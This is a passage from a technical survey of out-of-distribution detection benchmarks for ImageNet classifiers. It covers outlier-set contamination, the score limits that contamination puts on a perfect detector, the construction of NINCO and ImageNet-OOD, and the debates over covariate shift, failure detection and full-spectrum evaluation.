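The published shares are based on the stricter definition of an outlier. Under the looser definition that Zhang and colleagues use, only categorical contamination is an error. The shares combine both kinds of contamination, so it is unclear how much lower they would be under the looser definition.

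### The best score a perfect detector can reach

Contamination limits the scores of a detector that makes no mistakes. Let $q$ be the contaminated share of an outlier set, $a$ the share of contaminated images that the detector accepts, and $b$ the share of true outliers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{FPR95} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b .$$

A perfect detector rejects every true outlier, so $b = 0$. If contaminated images score like other images of known classes, the threshold accepts 95% of them, so $a = 0.95$. The perfect detector's FPR95 is then $0.95\,q$ instead of zero.

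AUROC splits in the same way. Let $A_c$ be the AUROC on the contaminated images alone and $A_t$ the AUROC on the true outliers alone:

$$\text{AUROC} = q\,A_c + (1-q)\,A_t .$$

A perfect detector has $A_t = 1$. If it scores contaminated images like ordinary ID images, then $A_c = \tfrac12$ and its AUROC is $1 - q/2$.

For Places, $q$ is 0.595, so the perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0.95 × 0.595, or 56.5%, and an AUROC of 1 − 0.595/2, or about 70%. For SSB-hard, $q$ is 0.416, which gives an FPR95 of 39.5% and an AUROC of 79.2%. The table shows these limits for the sets that matter most in current benchmarks.

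| Outlier set | Contaminated share | FPR95 of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98.8% |

A detector can score below 56.5% on Places only by rejecting more images that show a training class, such as hay, seashore or coral reef. The formula for FPR95 implies that $a$ is at most FPR95 divided by $q$, so a lower score requires the detector to reject more of these images. A detector with an FPR95 of 30% accepts at most about half of them, although it accepts 95% of ordinary ID images.

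Published results suggest that some detectors score below these limits. NegLabel uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to compare each image with the class names and thousands of unrelated words. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* gives its published FPR95 as 25.4%, averaged over iNaturalist, Places, Textures and SUN. The four values therefore add up to 101.6 points, and the limits for the first three sets add up to 83.2, which leaves 18.4 for SUN. If contaminated images scored like ordinary ID images, NegLabel would have to reject every true outlier in the first three sets and accept no more than 18% of the SUN images. The same detector accepts 46% of the outliers in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, so near-perfect detection is unlikely. More likely, it rejects many contaminated images, perhaps because the training-class object is small or in the background.

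The scores on SSB-hard are compatible with its limit of 79.2%, but they do not rule out the same effect. Among the post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1K, ASH has the best near-OOD average, with a mean AUROC of 78.2% across SSB-hard and NINCO. If its AUROC on SSB-hard cannot exceed 79.2%, ASH needs at least 77.1% on NINCO to reach that average, which is not a demanding score.

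A rough estimate is possible for MSP, whose near-OOD average is 76.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.5% for MSP on NINCO with a different ResNet-50. Together, these imply about 70.5% on SSB-hard. If the contaminated images have an $A_c$ of 50%, the true outliers in SSB-hard must have an AUROC of 85%. That would make them easier to detect than NINCO's, although SSB's designers chose the classes for their closeness to ImageNet's. If $A_c$ is 60%, the true outliers' AUROC falls to a more plausible 78%. Contaminated images in SSB-hard therefore probably score somewhat lower than ordinary ID images. The estimate mixes two networks and two ways of averaging, so it can show the direction of the error but not its size.

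### Why better classifiers lose points

A stronger classifier recognises more of the objects in the background, so it accepts more of the contaminated images. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50, whose thresholds both lie at a softmax probability of 38%. One photograph from Places shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The transformer identifies the pole, which is a training class, and is confident enough to accept the image. The ResNet-50 recognises nothing and rejects it. In another photograph, a flying fox hangs near some oranges. The transformer accepts the image because of the oranges, while the ResNet-50 wrongly guesses "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejects it. The benchmark counts both of the transformer's acceptances as errors and both of the ResNet-50's rejections as correct.

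Contamination can change the scores substantially. Suppose two classifiers each accept 40% of the true outliers in Places, while the stronger one accepts 90% of the contaminated images and the weaker one 50%. The formula above gives an FPR95 of 69.8% for the stronger classifier and 46.0% for the weaker one. The stronger classifier scores 24 points worse, even though it rejects true outliers equally well and recognises known classes much better.

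Bitterwolf and colleagues also measured how removing the contaminated images affects detection results. They ran MSP and the Mahalanobis detector with a vision transformer on the original 400-image samples from four sets, and then on the cleaned versions. FPR95 fell for both detectors on all four sets, in some cases by more than half. The table shows the fall in percentage points on the two most contaminated sets.

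| Outlier set | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 25.6 | 33.2 |
| Places | 19.6 | 26.3 |

Contamination had therefore hidden about 7.6 points of the Mahalanobis detector's advantage on Species and 6.7 points on Places. Removing the contaminated images lowers FPR95 by $q(a-b)$, where $a-b$ is the detector's acceptance rate for contaminated images minus its rate for true outliers, so contamination raises FPR95 more for a detector that better separates known classes from new ones. Dividing the falls in FPR95 by $q$ gives a difference of about 58 points for the Mahalanobis detector on Species, compared with 45 for MSP. On Places, the differences were 44 and 33 points.

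For Species, Bitterwolf and colleagues add that more than 85% of one strong detector's "false positives" contained a training class, but they don't name the detector. If it is the Mahalanobis detector from the same experiment, the figures imply that it accepted between 58% and 76% of the contaminated images, well below the 95% that the limits above assume. That would suggest that contaminated images are harder to recognise than ordinary ID images.

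Rankings also differ between the older sets and NINCO. Across all the detectors tested on one vision transformer, ViM had the lowest mean FPR95 on the older sets and the Mahalanobis detector had the lowest on NINCO, while relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. These changes cannot be attributed to contamination alone, because NINCO also contains different kinds of objects. More accurate classifiers do not always rise in the ranking on NINCO. With MSP as the detector, transformers pretrained with CLIP were the strongest models on the older sets, but a slightly less accurate ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) overtook them on NINCO. The penalty for recognising background objects was evidently too small to push the most accurate models down the ranking on the older sets.

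### How the inspectors built NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult outlier set for ImageNet-1K requires looking at every image. Automatic filtering would require a detector that already solves the problem the set is supposed to test. They therefore made NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) by hand, in three steps.

They began by choosing 64 classes that were varied, difficult and absent from ImageNet-1K. Thirty-five came from Species, seven from the food photograph collection Food-101, and the rest from Places, smaller object collections, ImageNet-21K and websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They could not sample classes at random, because there is no list of everything a classifier might encounter.

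They then checked each class against WordNet, biological classifications and Wikipedia, using a strict reading of the ImageNet labels. Each label has several keywords that are supposed to be synonyms but sometimes differ in meaning. The orangutan class, for example, lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean species. A photograph of a Sumatran orangutan fits the first keyword but not the second, so they would not use it as an outlier. Northern elephant seals passed the check because they lack the external ears of sea lions, which are an ImageNet class.

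Finally, they inspected every image themselves rather than hiring outside labellers. They removed ambiguous images, any image in which a training class was even partly visible, and images without a visible object of the outlier class, such as those showing only animal tracks. Since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, the screen showed the five training classes that a vision transformer ranked most likely for each image. However, inspectors were more likely to miss an object if its class was not among those five. Any contamination that remains in NINCO would then consist mostly of objects that this kind of network does not recognise.

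NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Most classes have about 100 images, but the smallest, the horse hoof clam, has 31, and the largest, the two-toed amphiuma, a salamander, has 176. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute FPR95 for each class and average the results, so one clam photograph counts nearly six times as much as one amphiuma photograph. OpenOOD computes one AUROC for the whole set, so NINCO scores from the two sources are not directly comparable, even for the same detector and classifier.

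Some classes remain hard for the best detector tested, the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table compares its FPR95 with that of MSP on the same network.

| Outlier class | Training class it resembles | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 100% | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 90% | 91% |
| Donuts | Bagel | 81% | 84% |
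| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 86% | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 67% | 69% |

The Mahalanobis detector cut the mean FPR95 over all 64 classes from 51.9% to 27.5%, but it hardly helped on these five. The five classes somewhat understate its overall performance, because it does badly on them. It also did worse than MSP on some other classes, including high heels (FPR95 of 80% against 47%). Its largest gains were on classes such as the cyanobacterium *M. wesenbergii* (3% against 97%) and the redbreast sunfish (2% against 76%).

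The fur seal images contain enough information to distinguish the animals from sea lions. A transformer trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of the images as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. Training on only the 1,000 classes does not require a classifier to learn this distinction.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also supply the 2,715 clean images that remained after they inspected the older sets, and synthetic tests such as plain black images. Critics object that NINCO's images differ from ImageNet's in appearance as well as in class.

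### SSB-hard in the standard benchmark

Version 1 of OpenOOD included Species (57.0% contaminated) and ImageNet-O (20.2%) among its ImageNet outlier sets. Zhang and colleagues dropped both from version 1.5 and adopted NINCO, but they paired it with SSB-hard, which is 41.6% contaminated. NINCO and SSB-hard each contribute half of the near-OOD average.

They describe SSB-hard's size and source in their account of the ImageNet benchmark but do not mention its contamination, although they cite Bitterwolf and colleagues for NINCO. They did remove more than 2,000 overlapping images for the CIFAR benchmarks. Their SSB-hard has 980 classes, while Bitterwolf and colleagues describe one with 1,000, so the two versions may differ. The difference cannot matter much, because even if every image in the 20 missing classes showed a training class, leaving those classes out would lower the contaminated share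 only to about 40%.

SSB-hard has the advantage of coming from the same source as ImageNet-1K. NINCO lacks this advantage because only one of its classes, 97 photographs of bagpipes, comes from ImageNet-21K. This supports using a cleaned SSB-hard rather than the current one. The clean part of the 400-image sample has fewer than 240 images, which is too few to replace SSB-hard.

Under the assumptions above, contamination would limit a perfect detector to an average near-OOD AUROC of 89.6% on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark (79.2% on SSB-hard and 100% on NINCO). The best post-hoc detector averages 78.2%, which is 11 points below that limit and 22 points below 100%. Contamination also makes progress look smaller than it is. If a new detector raised AUROC by ten points on the true outliers of both sets, its near-OOD average would rise by only about eight.

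The ranking is sensitive to how detectors treat the contaminated images. These images make up 41.6% of one of two equally weighted sets, so they carry 20.8% of the near-OOD average. Detectors in places two to eight lie within 1.5 points of each other, and a difference of about seven points in $A_c$, the AUROC on the contaminated images, is enough to produce a gap that size. A detector gets a higher $A_c$ when it more often ranks images with a visible training class as unfamiliar. Some of the order in the middle of the table may therefore reflect mistakes that raise a detector's score.

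Contamination affects FPR95 more because OpenOOD treats OOD images as the positive class. To flag 95% of SSB-hard, a perfect detector must flag 88% of the contaminated images. If those images score like ID images, it also flags 88% of the ID images, so its FPR95 is 88%, compared with 39.5% when ID is the positive class.

Contamination also makes the meaning of "near-OOD" less clear. Zhang and colleagues classed SSB-hard as near-OOD because detectors do badly on it, but detectors do badly on any set in which many supposed outliers are really ID images. By this criterion, Places would also have counted as near-OOD, although it is difficult partly because it contains hayfields and seashores that a detector is right to accept.

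Mislabelled outliers may also affect the comparison between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, which use the same outliers. For ImageNet-200, an image of a cucumber is contaminated only if cucumber is one of the 200 classes, so the contaminated share of SSB-hard should be lower than for ImageNet-1K. Nobody in this literature has reported that share for ImageNet-200. MSP's near-OOD AUROC is 83.3% on ImageNet-200 and 76.0% on ImageNet-1K, and some of the difference may come from mislabelled outliers rather than from the number of classes or the change of network.

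The far-OOD group is less contaminated but still not clean. It combines the iNaturalist plants and OpenImage-O with Textures, which Zhang and colleagues trace to the 2021 benchmark by Huang and Li. If they use the full Textures set, a perfect detector's far-OOD average is about 94.5%, and small differences between detectors near this level are weak evidence of how well they reject real outliers.

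### Later checks and continued use of the old sets

A second audit, in 2026, examined the four outlier sets that Huang and Li introduced for ImageNet: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports a photograph that occurs in both Places and the ImageNet validation set. Both copies are 600 × 480 pixels with the same framing, and 72.9% of their colour values are exactly equal. The remaining differences are tiny and come from resaving the file. The Places file name identifies the picture as an igloo. In a test that uses both sets, the same picture therefore appears as both a known class and an outlier.

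One duplicate has a negligible effect on an average over thousands of images, and the paper does not estimate how many more there are. Its other three examples are pairs of similar but distinct photographs. Still, the duplicate confirms that choosing classes by name does not even guarantee that the images are new.

The paper also measures how close the old outliers are to ImageNet. It uses 25 validation images from each of the 1,000 classes as a reference gallery and the other 25 as ID test images. For every test image and for 5,000 images from each outlier set, it finds the most similar gallery image according to CLIP. At the similarity threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the outliers also pass.

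The paper warns against reading this result as a contamination rate. The range includes the iNaturalist plants, only 2.5% of which show a training class. A pass rate near 95% for both groups means that nearest-neighbour similarity with a small gallery fails to separate them at this threshold, so the result reflects a weakness of this detector as much as a fault in the data.

The paper moves to OpenOOD's version 1.5 as a way of "avoiding these known benchmark issues". Version 1.5 drops Places and SUN, but it keeps Textures and adds SSB-hard, which is more contaminated than Textures. The paper also uses the old four sets, but only to check that its versions of two detectors reproduce the published results. Comparison with earlier work thus keeps a flawed test in use, as it does with the resized CIFAR outliers.

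NINCO can also become contaminated when researchers use it with a different ID dataset. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* tests detectors on 17 ID datasets and uses OpenOOD's ImageNet outliers, including NINCO, for many of them. One of these ID datasets is Food-101, from which Bitterwolf and colleagues took seven NINCO classes, including donuts, waffles and French fries. These classes supply 607 of NINCO's 5,879 images, so about 10% of NINCO belongs to training classes when Food-101 is the ID set. The paper states that it does not filter out such overlaps and treats these tests as stress tests, not as strict tests of detecting new classes.

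## ImageNet-OOD and the dispute over what should be detected

An outlier set with no training classes can still give misleading results if its photographs come from a different source than ImageNet. They may differ in style, framing or quality, and a detector can flag them for that reason alone. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) raise this objection to NINCO and OpenImage-O in *ImageNet-OOD*, presented at ICLR 2024. They argue that sets with few images or classes, or with images gathered differently from ImageNet's, can introduce covariate shift that detectors exploit. Their alternative dataset, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21K, and uses ImageNet-1K as the ID set.

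### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues started from a cleaned-up version of ImageNet-21K and removed the ImageNet-1K classes, along with every class above or below them in WordNet. They removed "frozen dessert", for example, because it includes ice cream. They also removed everything below "organism", because WordNet mixes biological ranks with everyday categories. An automatic check would miss the overlap between herbivores and cows, for instance, because WordNet does not place "cattle" under "herbivore".

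This left 5,074 candidates. Checking each one against all 1,000 training classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so they considered only candidates that share a direct parent with a training class, as the coffee maker does with the microwave. That left 2,874 classes and 13,831 pairs to check, and they chose 1,000 of those classes by hand.

They then removed classes that a broader reading of the training labels would include. For example, a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles could be seen as an animal-and-vehicle classifier, which would make a cat an unusual example of a known category. Finally, they examined the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet's validation images, as measured by a ResNet-50's features, and discarded lookalikes. They removed aqualungs at this stage because nearly all the pictures show a scuba diver, which is a training class.

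The manual work took about 26 hours and was less thorough than NINCO's image-by-image inspection. The final classes include "pizzeria" and "volleyball net", although pizza and volleyball are training classes. Some photographs in these two classes probably count as contaminated under the stricter definition of an outlier, but Yang and colleagues do not report a contamination rate.

Removing organisms also narrows the test. Animals make up about 40% of ImageNet-1K's classes, but the published ImageNet-OOD list has none, though it still has nine kinds of people, such as astronauts and nurses. ImageNet-OOD therefore cannot be used to test whether a detector would flag a fur seal that looks like a sea lion.

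### Drawings of known classes and photographs of new ones

To find out what detectors respond to, Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD, which has new classes in a familiar style, with ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes in new styles such as paintings, toys and tattoos.

They measured how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet-1K image, using the features of a network trained without labels on a separate photo collection. They split each dataset into 100 groups of similar distance and computed each group's AUROC against ImageNet-1K, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. They then fitted a line to each dataset,

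$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{distance},$$

so that a difference in $\alpha$ would show an effect that distance does not explain. For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct, but they overlapped for MSP. At a similar distance from the training images, the three newer detectors therefore flagged a drawing of a known object more readily than a photograph of an unknown one.

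The result depends on the distance measure, which may not match what is unfamiliar to the classifier. Also, $\alpha$ is the predicted AUROC at zero distance, so it does not fully describe the gap at other distances if the two slopes differ.

A low score on a drawing may also be justified, because classifiers often misread drawings. Yang and colleagues therefore looked only at correctly classified images. They set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD and measured the share of correctly classified images it also flagged. The table gives these percentages for ordinary photographs, ImageNet-C (photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions) and ImageNet-R.

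| Detector | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Maximum logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| KNN | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0 | 91.7 | 80.2 |

Maximum logit matches MSP on ordinary photographs but rejects 17 percentage points more of the renditions that the classifier classifies correctly. Misclassification cannot explain this gap, so it is stronger evidence of sensitivity to covariate shift than the fitted lines are.

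Yang and colleagues also give the example of one photograph of an ostrich. The ResNet-50 recognised it with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it above 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After they zoomed in, the classifier was still 98% confident and MSP still scored the photograph above 95.3% of the outliers, but energy scored it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. A single image cannot show how common this effect is.

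### Detectors on untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned no classes, so nothing should be in-distribution for it, and a good detector should have an AUROC near 50%. Yang and colleagues tested seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. The detectors flagged strongly blurred ImageNet photographs as outliers and tended to classify very noisy ones as in-distribution. On ImageNet-OOD they stayed near chance. Random DenseNet and Wide ResNet networks gave similar results, except for ViM on the DenseNet.

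The test confirms that low-level image statistics can drive these scores without any learning, as happened with the smoothness score on the resized CIFAR outliers. It also supports the claim that ImageNet-OOD resembles ImageNet-1K in such statistics. But it does not explain how trained networks behave, because the random networks tended to accept ImageNet-R as ID, while detectors on the trained ResNet-50 flagged it.

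### Nine detectors on thirteen networks

The main comparison covers nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROC in %. In the first two columns, ImageNet-1K is ID. In the third, ImageNet-R renditions are ID and ImageNet-OOD images are the outliers, so a score below 50% means that the detector usually scores renditions of known objects as more likely to be outliers than photographs of new objects.

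| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's lead disappears and ASH does slightly worse than MSP. The largest gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD is 0.9 points, from maximum cosine, which uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the detectors and MSP disagreed most. ViM tended to flag pictures that resemble textures, and ASH tended to flag pictures that contain text. OpenImage-O seemed to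 have more of both than ImageNet-OOD.

Covariate shift is a plausible reason for the shrinking gains, but the two outlier sets also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD is harder for every detector. Yang and colleagues did not run the detectors on NINCO, so their experiment does not establish that NINCO has the same fault.

ReAct's result needs caution because the method scored 16 points below MSP on ImageNet-OOD but had the second-best near-OOD score on OpenOOD's ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues took each detector's settings from its inventors' ImageNet experiments, and a cap on activations that suits one network may not suit all 13 networks. Maximum logit, maximum cosine and energy have no such settings, so their small gains are better evidence than ReAct's result.

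### New classes or the classifier's errors

In all these tests, a detector should flag images of new classes. Some researchers instead want it to flag the classifier's errors. In this approach, called failure detection, an image counts as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and as OOD otherwise, even if it belongs to a known class.

Yang and colleagues cite several papers on this side, including *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), in which Jaeger and colleagues argue that all methods meant to warn of errors should compete on a common benchmark that accounts for the classifier's accuracy. According to Yang and colleagues, Jaeger's group and three other groups all found that no modern detector improved on MSP at this task.

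Their own results are consistent with this. With ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD as the test images, MSP reaches 86.9% at failure detection, maximum cosine 84.8%, maximum logit 84.1% and ASH 81.0%. Maximum logit is 2.8 points worse than MSP at failure detection but 0.7 points better at detecting new classes, even though the new-class images count as OOD in both tests.

To explain this, they split the ID images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. If $c$ is the classifier's accuracy, $A_r$ the AUROC of the correctly classified images against the outliers, and $A_w$ the AUROC of the misclassified ones, then

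$$\text{AUROC} = c\,A_r + (1-c)\,A_w .$$

The table gives these components in %, and the AUROC for separating correct from misclassified ID images.

| Comparison | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID against OOD ($A_r$) | 86.9 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| Misclassified ID against OOD ($A_w$) | 54.7 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| Correctly classified ID against misclassified ID | 86.4 | 77.7 | 76.2 |

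With a ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, MSP has an AUROC of 0.762 × 86.9 + 0.238 × 54.7, or 79.2%. The same calculation for maximum logit gives 80.5%. Relative to MSP, correctly classified images lower maximum logit's AUROC by about 0.5 points and misclassified ones raise it by about 1.7, so its whole advantage comes from giving higher scores to images that the classifier gets wrong.

Whether this is progress depends on what the detector is for. It helps someone collecting images of new classes to extend a classifier, because misclassified images of known classes do not belong in the collection, but it lets more wrong answers through when the detector is meant to stop them.

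Failure detection measures what many users care about, but its labels depend on the classifier. Two networks make different mistakes, so the same photograph can count as ID for one and OOD for the other. New-class detection keeps the labels fixed, but it penalises a detector for sensibly flagging a picture that the classifier gets wrong.

### Full-spectrum results

Full-spectrum detection adds changed images of known classes, which the detector should accept. The table shows how the tests treat each kind of image.

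| Image | Standard benchmark | Full-spectrum | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a known class, right label | accept | accept | accept |
| Photograph of a known class, wrong label | accept | accept | flag |
| Drawing of a known class, right label | not tested | accept | accept |
| Drawing of a known class, wrong label | not tested | accept | flag |
| Photograph of a new class | flag | flag | flag |

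Zhang and colleagues ran OpenOOD's detectors in the full-spectrum setting and found that the near-OOD AUROC of most of them fell by more than 10 points on ImageNet-1K. MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest fall, from 72.85% to 66.17%.

An estimate of how the detectors treat the changed images alone follows from the size of the test sets. The full-spectrum benchmark adds 10,000 corrupted photographs, the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R and the 10,000 photographs in ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set, to the 45,000 ordinary ID images. If $A_s$ is the standard AUROC and $A_v$ the AUROC of the changed images against the same outliers, the full-spectrum AUROC is

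$$A_f = \tfrac{45}{95}\,A_s + \tfrac{50}{95}\,A_v .$$

For MSP, $A_s$ is 76.0% and $A_f$ is 60.8%, so $A_v$ is about 47%. The table shows the same calculation for MOS and two post-hoc detectors, GradNorm and SHE. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient as its score, and SHE compares an image's features with those of the training images in each class.

| Method | Standard near-OOD | Full-spectrum near-OOD | Changed images alone (estimate) |
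|---|---|---|---|
| MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 | 60 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 53 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 50 |
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47 |

The ranking of the four methods reverses between the two settings. Three separate changed images of known classes from new classes about as well as chance, and MOS does only slightly better. The far-OOD results are better, with a full-spectrum AUROC of 83.5% for GradNorm and 72.3% for MSP.

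These figures complicate the finding that MSP is the detector least sensitive to covariate shift. MSP has the largest fall of the four, but Yang and colleagues did not test the other three on changed images. Together, the two sets of results support at most the claim that MSP is less sensitive than the popular alternatives Yang and colleagues tested, such as energy, ViM and ReAct.

Changing how the network is trained helps with full-spectrum detection. The best near-OOD result that Zhang and colleagues report for this task on ImageNet-1K is 69.7%, from SHE on a network trained with AugMix, which artificially varies the training images. AugMix improved SHE by 8.5 points but MSP by only 2.4.

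Zhang and colleagues defend the full-spectrum setting by arguing that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog something new, and that a system loses correct answers when it refuses to answer on flagged images. The second argument holds only for images that the classifier gets right. On the combined ID images, the ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.2% to 54.4%. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all of these images, and the classifier would mislabel about 46% of them.

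### Open-set recognition and separate tests for each shift

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, instead treat covariate shift as worth detecting, but as a separate task. Their example is a car's vision system trained to recognise cars by day. One detector should warn that a bicycle is an unknown category, and another that it is now night, when the system may perform badly on familiar objects.

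The researchers, from the University of Hong Kong and the University of Oxford, first compared OOD detection with open-set recognition. They ran methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark, using a ResNet-18 and averaging five runs. Methods that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other. With standard training on CIFAR-10, the energy score averaged 94.5% on six OOD sets and 90.3% on four open-set tests, while MSP averaged 93.4% and 88.9%. Outlier exposure with MSP reached 98.6% and 93.2%. Three of the six OOD sets were iSUN and the cropped and resized LSUN images from the 2017 protocol, so the OOD averages are probably too high.

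They also compared the strongest activation in each of the network's four stages. Open-set images produced nearly the same activations as ID images in the early stages and differed only later. SVHN's house numbers already produced different activations in the early stages, and some datasets of this kind came closer to ID images in later stages. This agrees with the results on untrained networks, because early layers respond mainly to edges and textures. A new class in a familiar style can be detected only from what the network has learned about objects.

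Wang and colleagues then built a large-scale benchmark with separate tests for each type of shift. For ImageNet-1K, the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) provides new classes, and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R provide changed images of known classes. The table gives AUROC in % for a ResNet-50 with standard training. In all four columns, a high score means the detector flags the shifted images.

| Detector | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | SSB-easy | SSB-hard |
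|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.6 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Maximum logit | 67.9 | 86.7 | 80.3 | 75.1 |
| Energy | 68.1 | 87.0 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| ODIN | 63.7 | 85.6 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

Maximum logit beats MSP by 6.2 points on ImageNet-R but by only 0.12 and 0.04 points on the new classes. This independently supports the main result from ImageNet-OOD, with different outliers and separately trained networks. Contamination also limits the maximum SSB scores.

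Wang and colleagues count the 6.2 points as a success, which is partly why they recommend detectors such as maximum logit. In the full-spectrum setting, the same 6.2 points count as an error, because the detector is more likely to reject an origami dog that it should accept.

Outlier exposure lost its advantage at this scale. With photographs from Places as the training outliers and maximum logit as the score, the method raised AUROC from 80.3% to 82.4% on SSB-easy but lowered it from 86.7% to 80.5% on ImageNet-R and from 88.3% to 79.2% on the easy half of a bird-species benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute the method's earlier success largely to training outliers that resembled the test outliers, and found it hard to choose auxiliary images that cover the ways test data could differ from a large training dataset.

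### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

The researchers in this dispute all assume that a classifier's outputs or features can reveal which inputs to flag. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject that assumption for new classes. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns only the features that separate them. If an airplane shares some of those features, the classifier may call it a cat with high confidence.

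They distinguish two properties that detectors measure in place of the intended one. Feature-based detectors such as the Mahalanobis distance measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Logit-based detectors such as MSP measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. An OOD image can have features close to the training images and still get a confident label, while an ID image can have distant features or an uncertain label.

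Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as outliers. The network was 95% accurate, but training had not required it to tell dogs from cats. Their features almost entirely overlapped, so the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

To measure this problem on ImageNet-1K, they trained a linear classifier on the features of ID and OOD images. This "oracle" has access to the outliers, so they treat its remaining error as the minimum for any feature-based detector. The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD exceeded 5% even with features from the largest network they tested, DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data.

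The Mahalanobis distance uses all the feature dimensions, though only a few separate a given set of outliers from the ID images. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average across four networks. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the right directions requires knowing the outliers.

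Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several training classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as ID images, the logit-based detectors' AUROC against ImageNet-OOD fell to about 60%. The detectors were also close to chance on the "striped" images in Textures, where the classifier was as confident as on ID images.

Li and colleagues argue that the usual remedies leave the mismatch in place. Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most outlier sets but reduced its accuracy on changed images of known classes by more than 10%. An extra "unknown" class works only when the training outliers resemble those seen at test time. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class, detected bottles and cans well because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters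 and mice.

Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate uncertainty about a network's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows and would vanish with unlimited ID data, although outliers would still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, detection did get worse as training data increased.

A generative model does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a normal distribution with adjustable mean $\mu$, and its density is the detection score. The correct model, $\mu = 0$, gives an AUROC of 85.5%. As $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the ID data increasingly badly, yet the AUROC rises to 92.1%, the best possible value, because smaller numbers then get higher scores. If the outliers had a mean of −2 instead,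 the same model's AUROC would be only 7.9%.

### How far the argument holds

Li and colleagues show that these detectors can fail in principle, but with a large label set they fail less often than the three-class example suggests. A network trained on 1,000 classes has to learn many more distinctions, and MSP reaches almost 80% on ImageNet-OOD across 13 networks. The failure still occurs on realistic data, as with the fur seals in NINCO.

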